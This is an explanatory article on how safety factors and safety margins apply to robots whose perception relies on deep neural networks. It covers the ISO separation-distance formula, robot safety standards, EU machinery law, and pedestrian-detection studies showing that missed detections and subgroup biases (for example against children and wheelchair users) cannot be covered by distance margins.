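# Safety factors and safety margins for robots that rely on deep neural networks

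## What safety factors and safety margins are

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a system can withstand and the load its designers planned for. A safety margin is the difference between the same two quantities. Both measure reserve capacity, which designers add because their figures may be wrong. Builders have presumably always added some extra strength, but they started quantifying it fairly recently. According to *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term "safety factor" comes from an 1858 manual, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

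Robots raise the same problem in a less familiar form. Many rely on deep neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions whose numerical settings are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The network locates people and obstacles or chooses the robot's next movement, and its output is sometimes wrong. A robot that moves among people needs a reserve against those errors.

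### Ratio and difference

For example, engineers might design a scaffold platform to carry at most 500 kg of workers and materials, and calculate that it would fail at 2,500 kg (both figures exclude the platform's own weight). The safety factor is 2,500 / 500 = 5, and the safety margin is 2,500 − 500 = 2,000 kg. The factor has no unit, while the margin has the unit of the quantity being measured. A fixed factor requires a reserve that grows with the load, whereas a fixed margin is the same at any load. Hansson's example of a margin is the minimum distance between aeroplanes in the air, and the extra distance a robot keeps from people is also a margin.

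"Safety factor" can mean the factor that a rule requires or the factor that a design achieves. In the United States, a scaffold must support its own weight plus at least four times the maximum intended load, according to the *Scaffolding eTool*, a guide from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The required factor is 4 and the platform above achieves 5, so it passes.

Aerospace engineers combine the two numbers into one, which they call the "margin of safety". It is not a margin in the sense just given. NASA's *Strength and Life Assessment Requirements for Liquid Fueled Space Propulsion System Engines* (2025) defines it as

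margin of safety = allowable load / (applied load × required factor) − 1.

For the scaffold this gives 2,500 / (500 × 4) − 1 = 0.25, and any result of zero or more is a pass. Some textbooks define the margin of safety as the achieved factor minus one, which is the same formula with a required factor of 1. By that definition the scaffold's margin is 4. The same scaffold can therefore have a "margin" of 0.25, 4 or 2,000 kg, depending on the definition. For robots the plain difference is usually the most convenient of the three because it is in metres.

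### What a reserve is for

According to Hansson's summary of standard accounts of structural mechanics, a safety factor compensates for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error, for instance in design.

The first two are kinds of variation. Engineers can measure them and fit a probability curve to the results, but they have too little data on the extreme values, which are the ones that cause failures. Engineers often cannot tell from test results which of two standard curves is right, because the two nearly coincide in the middle and differ greatly at the extremes. The other three are errors in the calculation or in what it is based on. It is hard to see how a calculation could include an accurate correction for the chance that it is itself mistaken.

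Engineers require larger safety factors when they know less about a structure. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets a minimum factor against breaking of 1.4 for metal structures, provided that the loads are well defined and the material's properties are well characterised. For glass on uncrewed missions, the minimum is 3.0 if engineers test the part, and 5.0 if the glass is unpressurised and they check it by analysis alone. Glass always contains flaws, and strengths taken from the literature can be misleading, so the larger factors allow for uncertainty about its strength. NASA also warns that raising the factor does not by itself justify omitting the test.

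*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) argues that decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty explains much of this practice. A decision is made under *risk* when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, and under *uncertainty* when they are unknown or known only roughly. Under uncertainty, some of the outcomes may also be unknown. Uncertainty is *epistemic* when it comes from a lack of knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain. Hansson's examples are a gambler at a roulette table, who decides under risk, and a guest choosing between two dinner parties, who decides under uncertainty.

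The standard way to calculate risk, as Gutfraind and Bier (2025) describe it in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, is to list every adverse event, multiply each event's yearly frequency by its consequence, and add up the products. A safety factor doesn't require such a list. Gutfraind and Bier see an advantage in this kind of robustness because engineers can build it in without deciding in advance exactly how people will use the system.

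Although some decision theorists hold that probability can express every kind of uncertainty, *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both approaches. Probabilistic analysis helps them set priorities and judge what a safety measure achieves, but in most applications it cannot provide an objective probability of failure. The conclusion seems at least as sound for neural networks as for bridges. Engineers can measure a robot's failure rate in one warehouse, but how far that rate holds in the next one is uncertain in a way they cannot objectively quantify.

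Reserves are one strategy among several. Möller and Hansson collected 24 principles from the literature of safety engineering and sorted them into four groups:

- *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard altogether. An airship without hydrogen needs no apparatus to stop the hydrogen igniting.
- *Safety reserves* are the factors and margins.
- *Safe failure* means that the system stays harmless when it breaks down, as with an electrical fuse, or the dead man's handle that stops a train when the driver falls asleep.
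- *Procedural safeguards* lie outside the machine: training, audits, posted warnings.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies all four to machine learning. In that setting, inherently safe design means preferring models that people can interpret and inputs that have a causal connection to the outcome. Safe failure means a "reject option", in which the model gives no answer and a person decides instead. Procedural safeguards are careful interface design and publishing code and data for others to audit. The reserve is a training objective that limits how far a model may fall short of the best possible model when conditions are unfavourable.

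The reject option suits a hospital or a bank better than a moving machine. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that no person can step in within milliseconds, which leaves only something like a dead man's switch that stops operations in a reasonable manner. A robot also needs room to stop, so it can fail safely only if it keeps enough distance in reserve.

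### A robot that relies on a network

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based robots, describes how these robots work as a loop. In a cart that carries parts through a warehouse, for example, sensors such as cameras and a laser scanner measure the surroundings. A perception network turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and distances. A planner, which may be hand-written software, chooses a path and a speed. A controller calculates the motor commands needed to follow the path and uses feedback to correct them. The motors turn the wheels, and the sensors then measure the result.

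Each stage can go wrong, and the resulting failures may look the same from outside. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a gripper closes on a cup and fails to hold it. The failure alone doesn't show whether the estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable, or the movement was late. An engineer who adds a margin for position errors has not allowed for late movement unless the margin is large enough to cover both.

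Some robots replace the separate stages with a single network, a learned policy, that takes in camera images and outputs actions. Current policies usually also take an instruction in words, which makes them vision-language-action policies. This design makes it harder to add a margin. In the cart with separate stages, an engineer can subtract half a metre from the estimated distance to the nearest person. A network that maps images straight to actions may not contain that distance in readable form, in which case the margin has to be built into the training or into a separate check on the actions.

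Perception networks commonly mark an object with a *bounding box*, the rectangle (or, in three dimensions, the cuboid) that encloses it. The usual score for a box is its *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pallet truck, viewed from above, fills a rectangle 2.0 m long and 1.0 m wide, and the network predicts a box of the right size but shifted 0.2 m along the truck's length. The shared area is 1.8 m² and the total area is 2.0 + 2.0 − 1.8 = 2.2 m², so the IoU is 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82. A perfect match scores 1, and boxes that do not touch score 0. A 0.2 m shift in the opposite direction would also score 0.82, but for a cart approaching from one end, only one of these errors makes the truck appear farther away than it is.

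### Load and capacity for a network

Neither "load" nor "capacity" has an obvious meaning for a neural network. For robots, the most useful definition of load is the error in the network's current estimate, and capacity is then the largest error the rest of the robot can tolerate without hitting anyone.

Suppose a robot cart keeps 0.5 m more than its protective separation distance, which is the least distance at which it can still stop before contact. If the network places a worker 0.2 m further away than she really is, the safety margin is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m and the safety factor is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If the error is 0.6 m, the margin is −0.1 m and the cart may not stop in time. If the network does not detect the worker, the cart has no distance to which it can add the 0.5 m.

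The analogy holds reasonably well so far, but it is weaker when it comes to how the two quantities are measured. Engineers can pull samples of steel until they break and learn a good deal about the next beam from the same process. Most structural steel also gives some warning, because it bends before it breaks. For metal, NASA sets a factor of 1.4 against breaking, but only 1.0 or 1.25, depending on the test method, against permanent bending. Metal is sometimes less predictable. A small change in stress can greatly change how many cycles a part survives, and NASA has an extra factor for that alone. But engineers know where this happens and can measure it.

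A network has no single strength to measure, because its error depends on the input and can jump between two inputs that look alike to a person. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, a 2021 review of some 300 papers by Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, reports that a trained network typically makes some errors even on test data that resemble its training data, and more when conditions change. It also reports that proving a deep network correct is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a general method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The review cites an analysis of car software in which about 40% of established software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that where the input space contains no training examples, the network's output reflects the form of model its designers happened to choose rather than evidence.

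A neural network is perhaps more like glass than steel, because glass has hidden flaws and fails suddenly. For glass, NASA uses a large safety factor and, in most cases, a proof test, in which engineers load the actual part beyond its expected maximum. The proof test works because a pane that has survived a heavy load will generally survive a lighter one of the same kind. Images can't be ranked this way. A network that finds a worker in dim light behind a shelf may still miss one in plain view whose clothing is unlike anything in its training data, so engineers can't test the network on the hardest image and infer that it will handle the rest.

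The cart does not meet NASA's two conditions for using its low factor either, since nobody can define in advance every scene the cart will meet, and nobody has characterised the network over all of them. A margin for a network needs its own evidence about how large the errors are and in which conditions they occur. The factors of 2 or 4 used in structural practice rest on long experience with particular materials, so it would be a mistake to multiply the cart's allowance by one of them.

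### Other meanings of "margin"

Machine-learning papers use "margin" for several quantities that are not reserves in this sense. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to a category by dividing the space of possible inputs into regions. Its margin is the distance from an input to the nearest border between regions, called the *decision boundary*. Engineers often treat a large distance as a sign of high confidence. Varshney and Alemzadeh think this is reasonable where training examples are plentiful, because the border then runs where the categories really overlap. Where examples are missing, the border's position is a guess, and they call the distance "fairly meaningless". The classifier can therefore put an unusual obstacle in the wrong category even when the input is far from any border.

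*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses the term in a second way, describing the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance in the open world. Read literally, this reverses the usual meaning, because a larger margin is worse.

The third is the size of disturbance to the input that a network tolerates. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, defines it using the images that the network classifies correctly. For each one, they look for the largest disturbance ε such that no change smaller than ε alters the category. In their experiments, ε limits how far any one pixel value may move. This largest ε differs from image to image, so the robustness margin is the value that it reaches for all but a small permitted share of the images, for instance 5%. In a hypothetical example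 from the paper, the margin is 0.44 for a permitted share of 5%, while only 8% of the images would withstand a disturbance of 2.

A robustness margin is a kind of reserve, with the disturbance as the load. But it is measured in pixel values and covers only images that the network already classifies correctly. A network could have a large robustness margin and still estimate a worker's position with an error of half a metre.

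## The distance a robot must keep from people

A robot that must not touch anyone has to start braking while people are still some distance away. Engineers call this the protective separation distance and calculate it with a formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots working alongside people. The warehouse cart added its half metre to this distance.

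*Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann, 2018) describes the specification's two ways of protecting people from a moving robot. Under *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person as long as the force, pressure and energy stay within the limits for the part of the body it touches. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot stops whenever anyone comes closer than the protective separation distance.

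### The formula term by term

Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, write the distance as

S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- v_h (T_r + T_s) is how far the person walks while the robot reacts (T_r) and brakes (T_s). If nothing measures the person's speed v_h, engineers use 1.6 m/s.
- v_r T_r is how far the robot travels at its speed v_r before it starts to brake.
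- S_s is the robot's stopping distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a part of the body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The 1.6 m/s speed and the intrusion distance C come from ISO 13855, the general standard on how far from a machine to place protective devices. C depends on the sensor. A scanner that sweeps a plane near the floor detects legs, but a person can lean or reach over the beam, so C may have to cover the length of an arm.

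The first three terms allow for movement, and a robot with perfect sensors would still need them. They already contain some reserve, because they assume a person walking straight at the robot at a brisk 1.6 m/s, which most people near a robot are not doing. They also simplify the person's travel, which is the integral of a changing speed over the time T_r + T_s. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, hold the speed at its current value, on the grounds that people change speed more slowly than robots do. Someone who breaks into a run during that time covers more ground than the formula allows.

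Escaida Navarro and colleagues work through an example for the UR10e, a robot arm from Universal Robots. Its controller runs 500 cycles a second, and they allow two cycles for the reaction.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 m/s × (0.004 s + 0.100 s) | 0.166 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 5 m/s × 0.004 s | 0.020 m |
| Stopping distance | robot setting | 0.050 m |
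| Robot's position uncertainty | robot setting | 0.00005 m |
| Total before C and Z_d | | 0.236 m |

The distance the person walks makes up about 70% of the total. However, the stopping distance of 50 mm looks too short. It would be right for a robot moving at 1 m/s, but one that brakes steadily from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 ms covers 0.25 m, which raises the total to 0.436 m. The published total is useful for seeing how the terms add up, but it is not suitable for installing a robot.

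### The same robot with a camera network

Now suppose a camera and a perception network locate the person with a typical error of 0.59 m, an illustrative figure from a study of how well networks locate pedestrians. An engineer who doubles this error for safety gets Z_d = 1.18 m. Leaving C aside, that is five times the other terms combined and brings the total to 1.42 m. With the longer stopping distance, Z_d is still 2.7 times the rest.

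The 4 ms in the example covers only the robot's own controller. The camera adds delay, and the network needs more time to receive and process each image. The person and robot approach each other at 6.6 m/s, so every extra 10 ms adds 66 mm to the required distance.

A robot can also respond to uncertainty by moving more slowly. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, rearrange a version of the formula to find the highest speed a robot may have at a given distance S from a person. With a for the robot's deceleration and U for the uncertainty of the perception system, the limit is

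v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(S − U)) − a T_r − v_h.

In one example, an arm brakes at 5 m/s² and reacts in 0.1 s, and a person 2 m away is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The arm may move at up to 2.6 m/s if the uncertainty is 0.1 m, but only 1.2 m/s if it is 1.18 m. It must have stopped by the time the person is within 0.26 m in the first case and 1.34 m in the second. In a small work cell, the larger distance could mean that the arm hardly moves while anyone is there.

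### Why a scanner has a specification and a network does not

Engineers can fill in most of the formula from measurements and data sheets. The current standard for industrial robots has an annex on how to measure stopping time and distance. For Z_d, engineers usually rely on a safety laser scanner, which sends out pulses of light and times the reflections. The manufacturer states a tolerance for the measured distance, which the engineer enters as Z_d, and the conditions under which it holds, such as the size and darkness of the object.

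The tolerance only helps while the scanner is working, so the manufacturer also gives a failure rate. *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), a Universal Robots article, explains the usual measure, the probability of dangerous failure per hour. For most industrial robots it must be below 10⁻⁶, or fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. Two older standards express the same requirement as a grade, which is performance level d (PL d) in ISO 13849-1 and safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) in IEC 61508.

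The limit applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brakes. If a scanner contributes 1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the safety controller 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the robot's stopping function 2 × 10⁻⁷ (invented but reasonable figures), the total is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit.

Nobody can state a comparable tolerance for a perception network, because its error depends on the scene, and doubling the typical error does not give one. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.59 m, about 2% would exceed twice that, 1.18 m, in the dangerous direction. At ten estimates a second, such an error would occur every four or five seconds. Most would do no harm, since people are seldom right at the edge of the protective distance, but this rate is far higher than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

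Engineers calculate the failure rate largely from data on how often components break down. But a network can overlook a worker while its computer is running correctly, so a failure rate for the hardware leaves out the most important kind of failure.

Engineers could try to measure the rate directly. If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, and such failures occur independently at a constant rate, then that rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. Running continuously, one robot would need more than 340 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about four months. The result would apply only to that version of the network and to places like the test sites. Engineers would also need another sensor to detect when the network had missed someone.

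### What the standards say

In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as delivered, and part 2 covers the finished installation. ISO (2025) incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into part 2, where the separation distance now has its own annex. The annex is normative, so an installation must comply with it to conform to the standard.

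The new edition also changes the minimum requirement for safety functions. The old one required PL d with a "category 3" design, in which no single fault disables the function. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the automation company KEBA, designers may now instead choose SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault, or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, gives PL d or SIL 2 as the default for the protective stop, which halts the robot when a protective device detects someone. Designers can depart from this default after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

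Both parts of ISO (2025) list cybersecurity among the main changes, but neither lists machine learning or has a heading for it.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee working on AI, and in January 2024 they published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. A technical report sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a network against it.

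The planned successor, TS 22440, would go further. ISO/IEC registered its first part, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. The second part is guidance, and its proposed scope again includes AI within a safety function. The third part gives examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law is more explicit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Part A of its first annex lists six categories of higher-risk product. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers must have every product in Part A assessed by a third party, according to the European Parliament's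 *Regulation on machinery products*.

A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four other conditions. Two of these fit learned components well. One is a lack of harmonised standards, which are the European standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply. The other is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology.

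The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term suggests a system that keeps learning in use, but most networks in robots stay fixed after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads it more broadly to include fixed networks, because their behaviour results from learning. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in the broad reading, but its argument has some merit because fixed networks can fail on unfamiliar scenes too. On the narrow reading, a fixed network that detects people would probably fall under "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". These are in Part B, for which third-party assessment is not compulsory.

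The Regulation also prohibits control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. These systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. In any control system, errors in the logic must not lead to hazardous situations. None of these provisions sets a numerical limit on how often a network may miss a person or how far off its estimate may be.

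The EU's AI Act was due to supply more detailed rules, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, leaves only a few of the Act's articles directly applicable to machinery. The European Commission must instead write the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act.

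Learned safety components could therefore spend up to eighteen months under the Machinery Regulation without these additional requirements. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised machinery standards for AI were available in August 2026, although the Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full. It says the change is meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* is more critical, arguing that workers can be seriously injured or killed if safety-critical AI fails.

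### Whether a network belongs in the safety function

A robot can often keep a safe distance from people without relying on a neural network, which is the simplest argument for leaving networks out of this function. A network can plan the robot's route and choose its movements while a scanner with a certified failure rate stops the robot whenever someone comes too close. The engineer then doesn't need a value for the network's error. A wrong estimate from the network may waste time, but the scanner still prevents contact with anyone it can detect. The robot and the person also increasingly block a camera's view as they get closer to each other, which better training will not fix. According to Escaida Navarro and colleagues, this becomes a problem at roughly 50 cm.

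The argument for allowing networks is that a zone scanner can detect that something has entered an area but cannot tell whether it is a hand, a head or a cardboard box. Švarný and colleagues call this safe but so inflexible that it prevents most collaborative work. In 2018 they instead used a depth camera and a network that locates points on the human body to control a small humanoid robot. The robot stopped when its hand came within 0.26 m of a person's wrist or 0.21 m of the nose. Adding 0.15 m for the head alone made the robot stop 0.36 m from the nose and left the distance for the wrist unchanged.

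They chose the basic distance of 5 cm arbitrarily, which was acceptable because the robot was so small and weak. The thresholds had no separate term for the network's error. They also pointed out that neither the camera nor the network was safety-rated.

A network that sees the whole body might also reduce C, because it can locate an outstretched hand that passes above a scanner's beam. That reduction would offset part of the large Z_d. Crude sensing can itself be dangerous if it causes needless stops, which Brandt warns annoy workers and tempt them to bypass the safety function.

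If the network can only make the robot slow down or stop earlier than the scanner would, its errors cannot remove the scanner's protection, and there is little reason to exclude it. But such a network cannot let the robot move faster or work closer to people. To do that, it must be able to override the scanner, for example by classifying the object in the zone as a box. A missed detection could then injure someone, so the engineer needs error figures, which are available for scanners but not for networks.

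*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that runs camera perception on two small computers in parallel, so that one can keep protecting people if the other fails. The paper presents this as a practical path towards category 3 and PL d, which is a more modest claim than certification. The second computer guards against hardware failure, but if both run the same network on similar images, both may overlook the same person. The design also multiplies the robot's longest braking distance by a safety factor of 1.5. Braking distance is among the quantities engineers can measure best, and the formula has no separate term for the error in the network's estimate of where the person is.

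## Why a network's average accuracy does not set a margin

The separation formula includes a term, Z_d, for the error in a person's position. Neither a perception network's published average error in metres nor the published percentage of people it detects is safe to use as Z_d. An average combines errors that extra distance can compensate for with errors that it cannot, and people whom the network locates well with people whom it often misses.

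### Four kinds of error

Suppose engineers test the warehouse cart's network on people at known distances and subtract the true distance from each estimate. A positive error then means that the network places the person too far away, which is the dangerous direction. The results will usually contain four kinds of error:

- *Bias* is the part of the error that keeps the same direction on average, for example because the camera sits at a slight tilt.
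- *Scatter* is the spread of the errors around their average, which engineers usually state as a standard deviation, σ.
- *Rare large errors* lie much further out than σ would suggest. A network might take the visible top half of a person behind a crate for a whole person much farther away.
- A *missed detection* is a person who is present but for whom the network reports nothing.

A margin can cover bias and scatter once engineers have measured them. It covers a rare large error only if it is larger than that error. It cannot cover a missed detection, because a missed object has no estimated distance to subtract the margin from.

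The usual summary of position errors is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. It combines bias and scatter in one number:

RMSE² = bias² + σ².

For example, a network might overstate distance by 0.30 m on average, with σ = 0.10 m and errors that follow a bell curve. An engineer who allows only for scatter sets a margin of 2σ, or 0.20 m. That is less than the average error, so the margin fails about 84% of the time. A margin of bias plus 2σ, or 0.50 m, fails about 2.3% of the time. Subtracting 0.30 m from every estimate and keeping the 0.20 m margin gives the same protection, provided that the bias is the same everywhere.

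This network has an RMSE of 0.32 m, but so do others that need quite different margins:

| Bias | σ | Margin that fails 2.3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| +0.30 m | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| 0 | 0.32 m | 0.63 m |
| −0.30 m | 0.10 m | none needed |

With a bias of −0.30 m, the network places people closer than they are. The robot then stops too early rather than too late.

Rare large errors cause a different problem, because the 2σ rule assumes a bell curve. Suppose a network has no bias, and 99% of its errors have a σ of 0.10 m while the other 1% have a σ of 1 m. The σ of all the errors together is 0.14 m. If the errors followed a bell curve with that σ, a 0.5 m margin would fail about 0.02% of the time. It fails about 0.31% of the time, or 16 times as often, and doubling the margin to 1 m only halves the failures.

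### A test on recorded pedestrians

Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured how much a margin helps when the network also misses people. They used public video of 898 pedestrians in three outdoor scenes, filmed from above by fixed cameras. The recordings include each person's ground position, marked by hand 2.5 times a second.

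The videos contain no robots, so Taiwo and Ekechi simulated them. They placed stationary robots, modelled as discs of radius 0.30 m, at 1 m intervals across the walkable area, which gave 78 to 130 robots per scene. For every pedestrian, robot and moment, a rule decided whether the robot should stop. Stopping was correct if the gap between person and robot was below a threshold of 0.30, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.00 m. Going ahead in such a case counted as missed danger, and stopping in any other case counted as an unnecessary stop.

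They compared three rules:

- The *planar rule* stops the robot if the estimated gap along the ground is below the threshold.
- The *planar rule with a 2σ margin* first subtracts twice the estimated standard deviation of the position error from the gap.
- The *lateral rule* uses only the sideways part of the distance, as the camera sees it. It ignores depth, which a single camera does not measure directly.

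The sideways part of a distance is never longer than the whole distance, so with accurate positions the lateral rule cannot miss a danger. But it stops the robot for people who are far away but in line with it. On the hand-marked positions, it missed no danger, and only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were necessary. In an earlier laboratory study of one participant, the same researchers had found no missed dangers, but unnecessary stops in 65% of frames. Missing no danger can follow from the geometry of the rule, so it is weak evidence of good perception.

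The test with real perception used YOLOv8m-Pose, a network that finds people and their joints, on two of the scenes, Zara01 and Hotel. It detected 43% of the pedestrians in Zara01 and 26% in Hotel. In a six-frame trial on the third scene, which the camera views from almost directly overhead, it detected only 9%, so that scene was used only with the hand-marked positions.

Three methods turned the detections into positions. The *ground-plane* method uses the camera's known geometry to match a point on the body, such as the ankles, to a point on the ground. The *learned-depth* method uses Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates relative depth from a single image. The *geometric* method estimates distance from the apparent height between the person's nose and knee. Taiwo and Ekechi fitted the settings on the first half of each recording and tested on the second half, using only pedestrians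 who had not appeared in the first.

| Method | Zara01 RMSE | Zara01 depth bias | Hotel RMSE | Hotel depth bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground plane | 0.59 m | −0.29 m | 0.51 m | +0.20 m |
| Learned depth | 0.81 m | +0.28 m | 0.68 m | +0.12 m |
| Geometric | 1.72 m | +0.69 m | 1.39 m | +0.12 m |

The 0.59 m is the typical error that the separation example used for Z_d. Sideways errors were similar for all three methods, at 0.20 to 0.26 m, so the methods differ almost entirely in depth error. The ground-plane method's bias has opposite signs in the two scenes, so an engineer who measured it in Zara01 and applied that correction in Hotel would have more than doubled the bias there.

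The three rules performed as follows with the ground-plane method and a threshold of 0.5 m. Missed danger is given as a share of the dangerous cases, and unnecessary stops as a share of the safe ones.

| Rule | Zara01 missed danger | Zara01 unnecessary stops | Hotel missed danger | Hotel unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar | 56.7% | 0.47% | 77.5% | 0.30% |
| Planar with 2σ margin | 37.9% | 3.27% | 65.2% | 3.37% |
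| Lateral | 38.8% | 5.75% | 70.6% | 3.45% |

The two scenes and four thresholds give eight test cases. With the ground-plane method, the 2σ margin never missed more danger than the lateral rule, and it caused fewer unnecessary stops in seven cases. With the geometric method, it missed less danger than the lateral rule in every case but caused 2.4 to 3.3 times as many unnecessary stops, because the margin was so large. The geometric method's σ was about 1.24 m in Zara01 and 0.98 m in Hotel, which gives margins of about 2.5 m and 2 m, so the robot stopped for people who were not close to it. Results for learned depth were mixed.

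Even with the good localiser, most of the danger that remained came from missed detections. Without a margin, 56.7% of dangerous cases in Zara01 were missed, 33.0 percentage points because the person had no estimated position and 23.7 because the position was wrong. A margin cannot help when there is no estimate, so it must have reduced only the second part, from 23.7 to 4.9 points. In Hotel, missing estimates accounted for 64.2 points, and the margin reduced the rest from 13.3 to 1.0. The margin therefore removed most of the misses caused by wrong positions, but even an infinite margin would have missed a third of the dangerous cases in Zara01 and nearly two thirds in Hotel. Reducing these misses requires a better detector or another sensor.

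These figures treat each pair of person and robot separately. A robot in a crowd may stop for one person and so protect another the network has missed. When Taiwo and Ekechi counted a stop for anyone nearby as protection, missed danger with the 2σ margin fell to 15.1% in Zara01 and 46.7% in Hotel. The robots then stood still unnecessarily for 11.7% and 14.0% of the time, compared with 1.1% without a margin. Missed detections also make a system look more efficient than it is, because an undetected person cannot cause an unnecessary stop.

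A margin based on the present error may also be too small by the time the robot has stopped. When the researchers used the ground-plane estimates in Zara01 to predict future positions, the RMSE grew from 0.64 m after 0.4 seconds to 1.46 m after 2 seconds. Predictions from the hand-marked positions were wrong by only 0.39 m after 2 seconds, so most of the growth came from measurement errors rather than from people changing course.

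The detection rates should not be applied to other robots. The cameras looked down from a height, and nobody had trained the detector for that view. A camera on a robot would probably detect more people. The robots also never moved, whereas a real robot's movements change what people do and what its camera records. The hand-marked positions contain errors that nobody has measured. The more general result is that a margin reduced some errors but could not reduce others.

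### Groups that the average hides

Suppose 95% of the people in a test are walking and 5% use wheelchairs. The network's errors are all below 0.3 m for the walkers and all above 0.6 m for the wheelchair users. A margin of 0.3 m then covers 95% of all cases but no wheelchair users. In general, a margin that fails in a share α of all cases can fail in up to α/p of the cases in a group that makes up a share p of the total, or in all of them if α/p is more than 1. Even a margin that covers 99% of all cases could fail for a fifth of the wheelchair users.

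The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives a similar example of a train whose obstacle detection works well in almost all cases but has difficulty with wheelchair users. It warns against treating a model's mistakes as random, because they often depend on characteristics of the input.

The clearest measured difference in detection is between children and adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images in which they had labelled the age group of 20,115 people. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. Only 591 of the labelled people were children, so the overall miss rate works out at about 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults. At night the detectors missed 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults, although the main night-time dataset contained only 68 children. Li and colleagues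 suggest that detectors miss more children partly because children look smaller in the image, and small objects are harder to detect.

These detectors are now several years old, but even the more accurate ones missed children more often than adults. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate for adults, 5.12%, and still missed 26.57% of the children. The test for detection was also lenient, because the predicted box needed an IoU of only just over 0.5. The 2.0 m pallet truck would pass that test even if the network placed it 0.65 m from its true position.

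Detection also depends on a person's posture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, which is how a person crossing the vehicle's path usually appears. They also did worse on people whose legs were parallel, as when standing still. Hidden legs and feet reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body did, which is a concern in a warehouse where pallets and crates often hide people's legs.

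The same study shows that a detector's miss rate depends on the cutoff engineers choose. The detector gives each possible person a score between 0 and 1, and the robot ignores detections that score below the cutoff. The miss rate of one detector, ALFNet, rose from 7% with no cutoff to 61% with a cutoff of 0.75, so a published miss rate means little without its cutoff. A lower cutoff finds more people but usually produces more false alarms.

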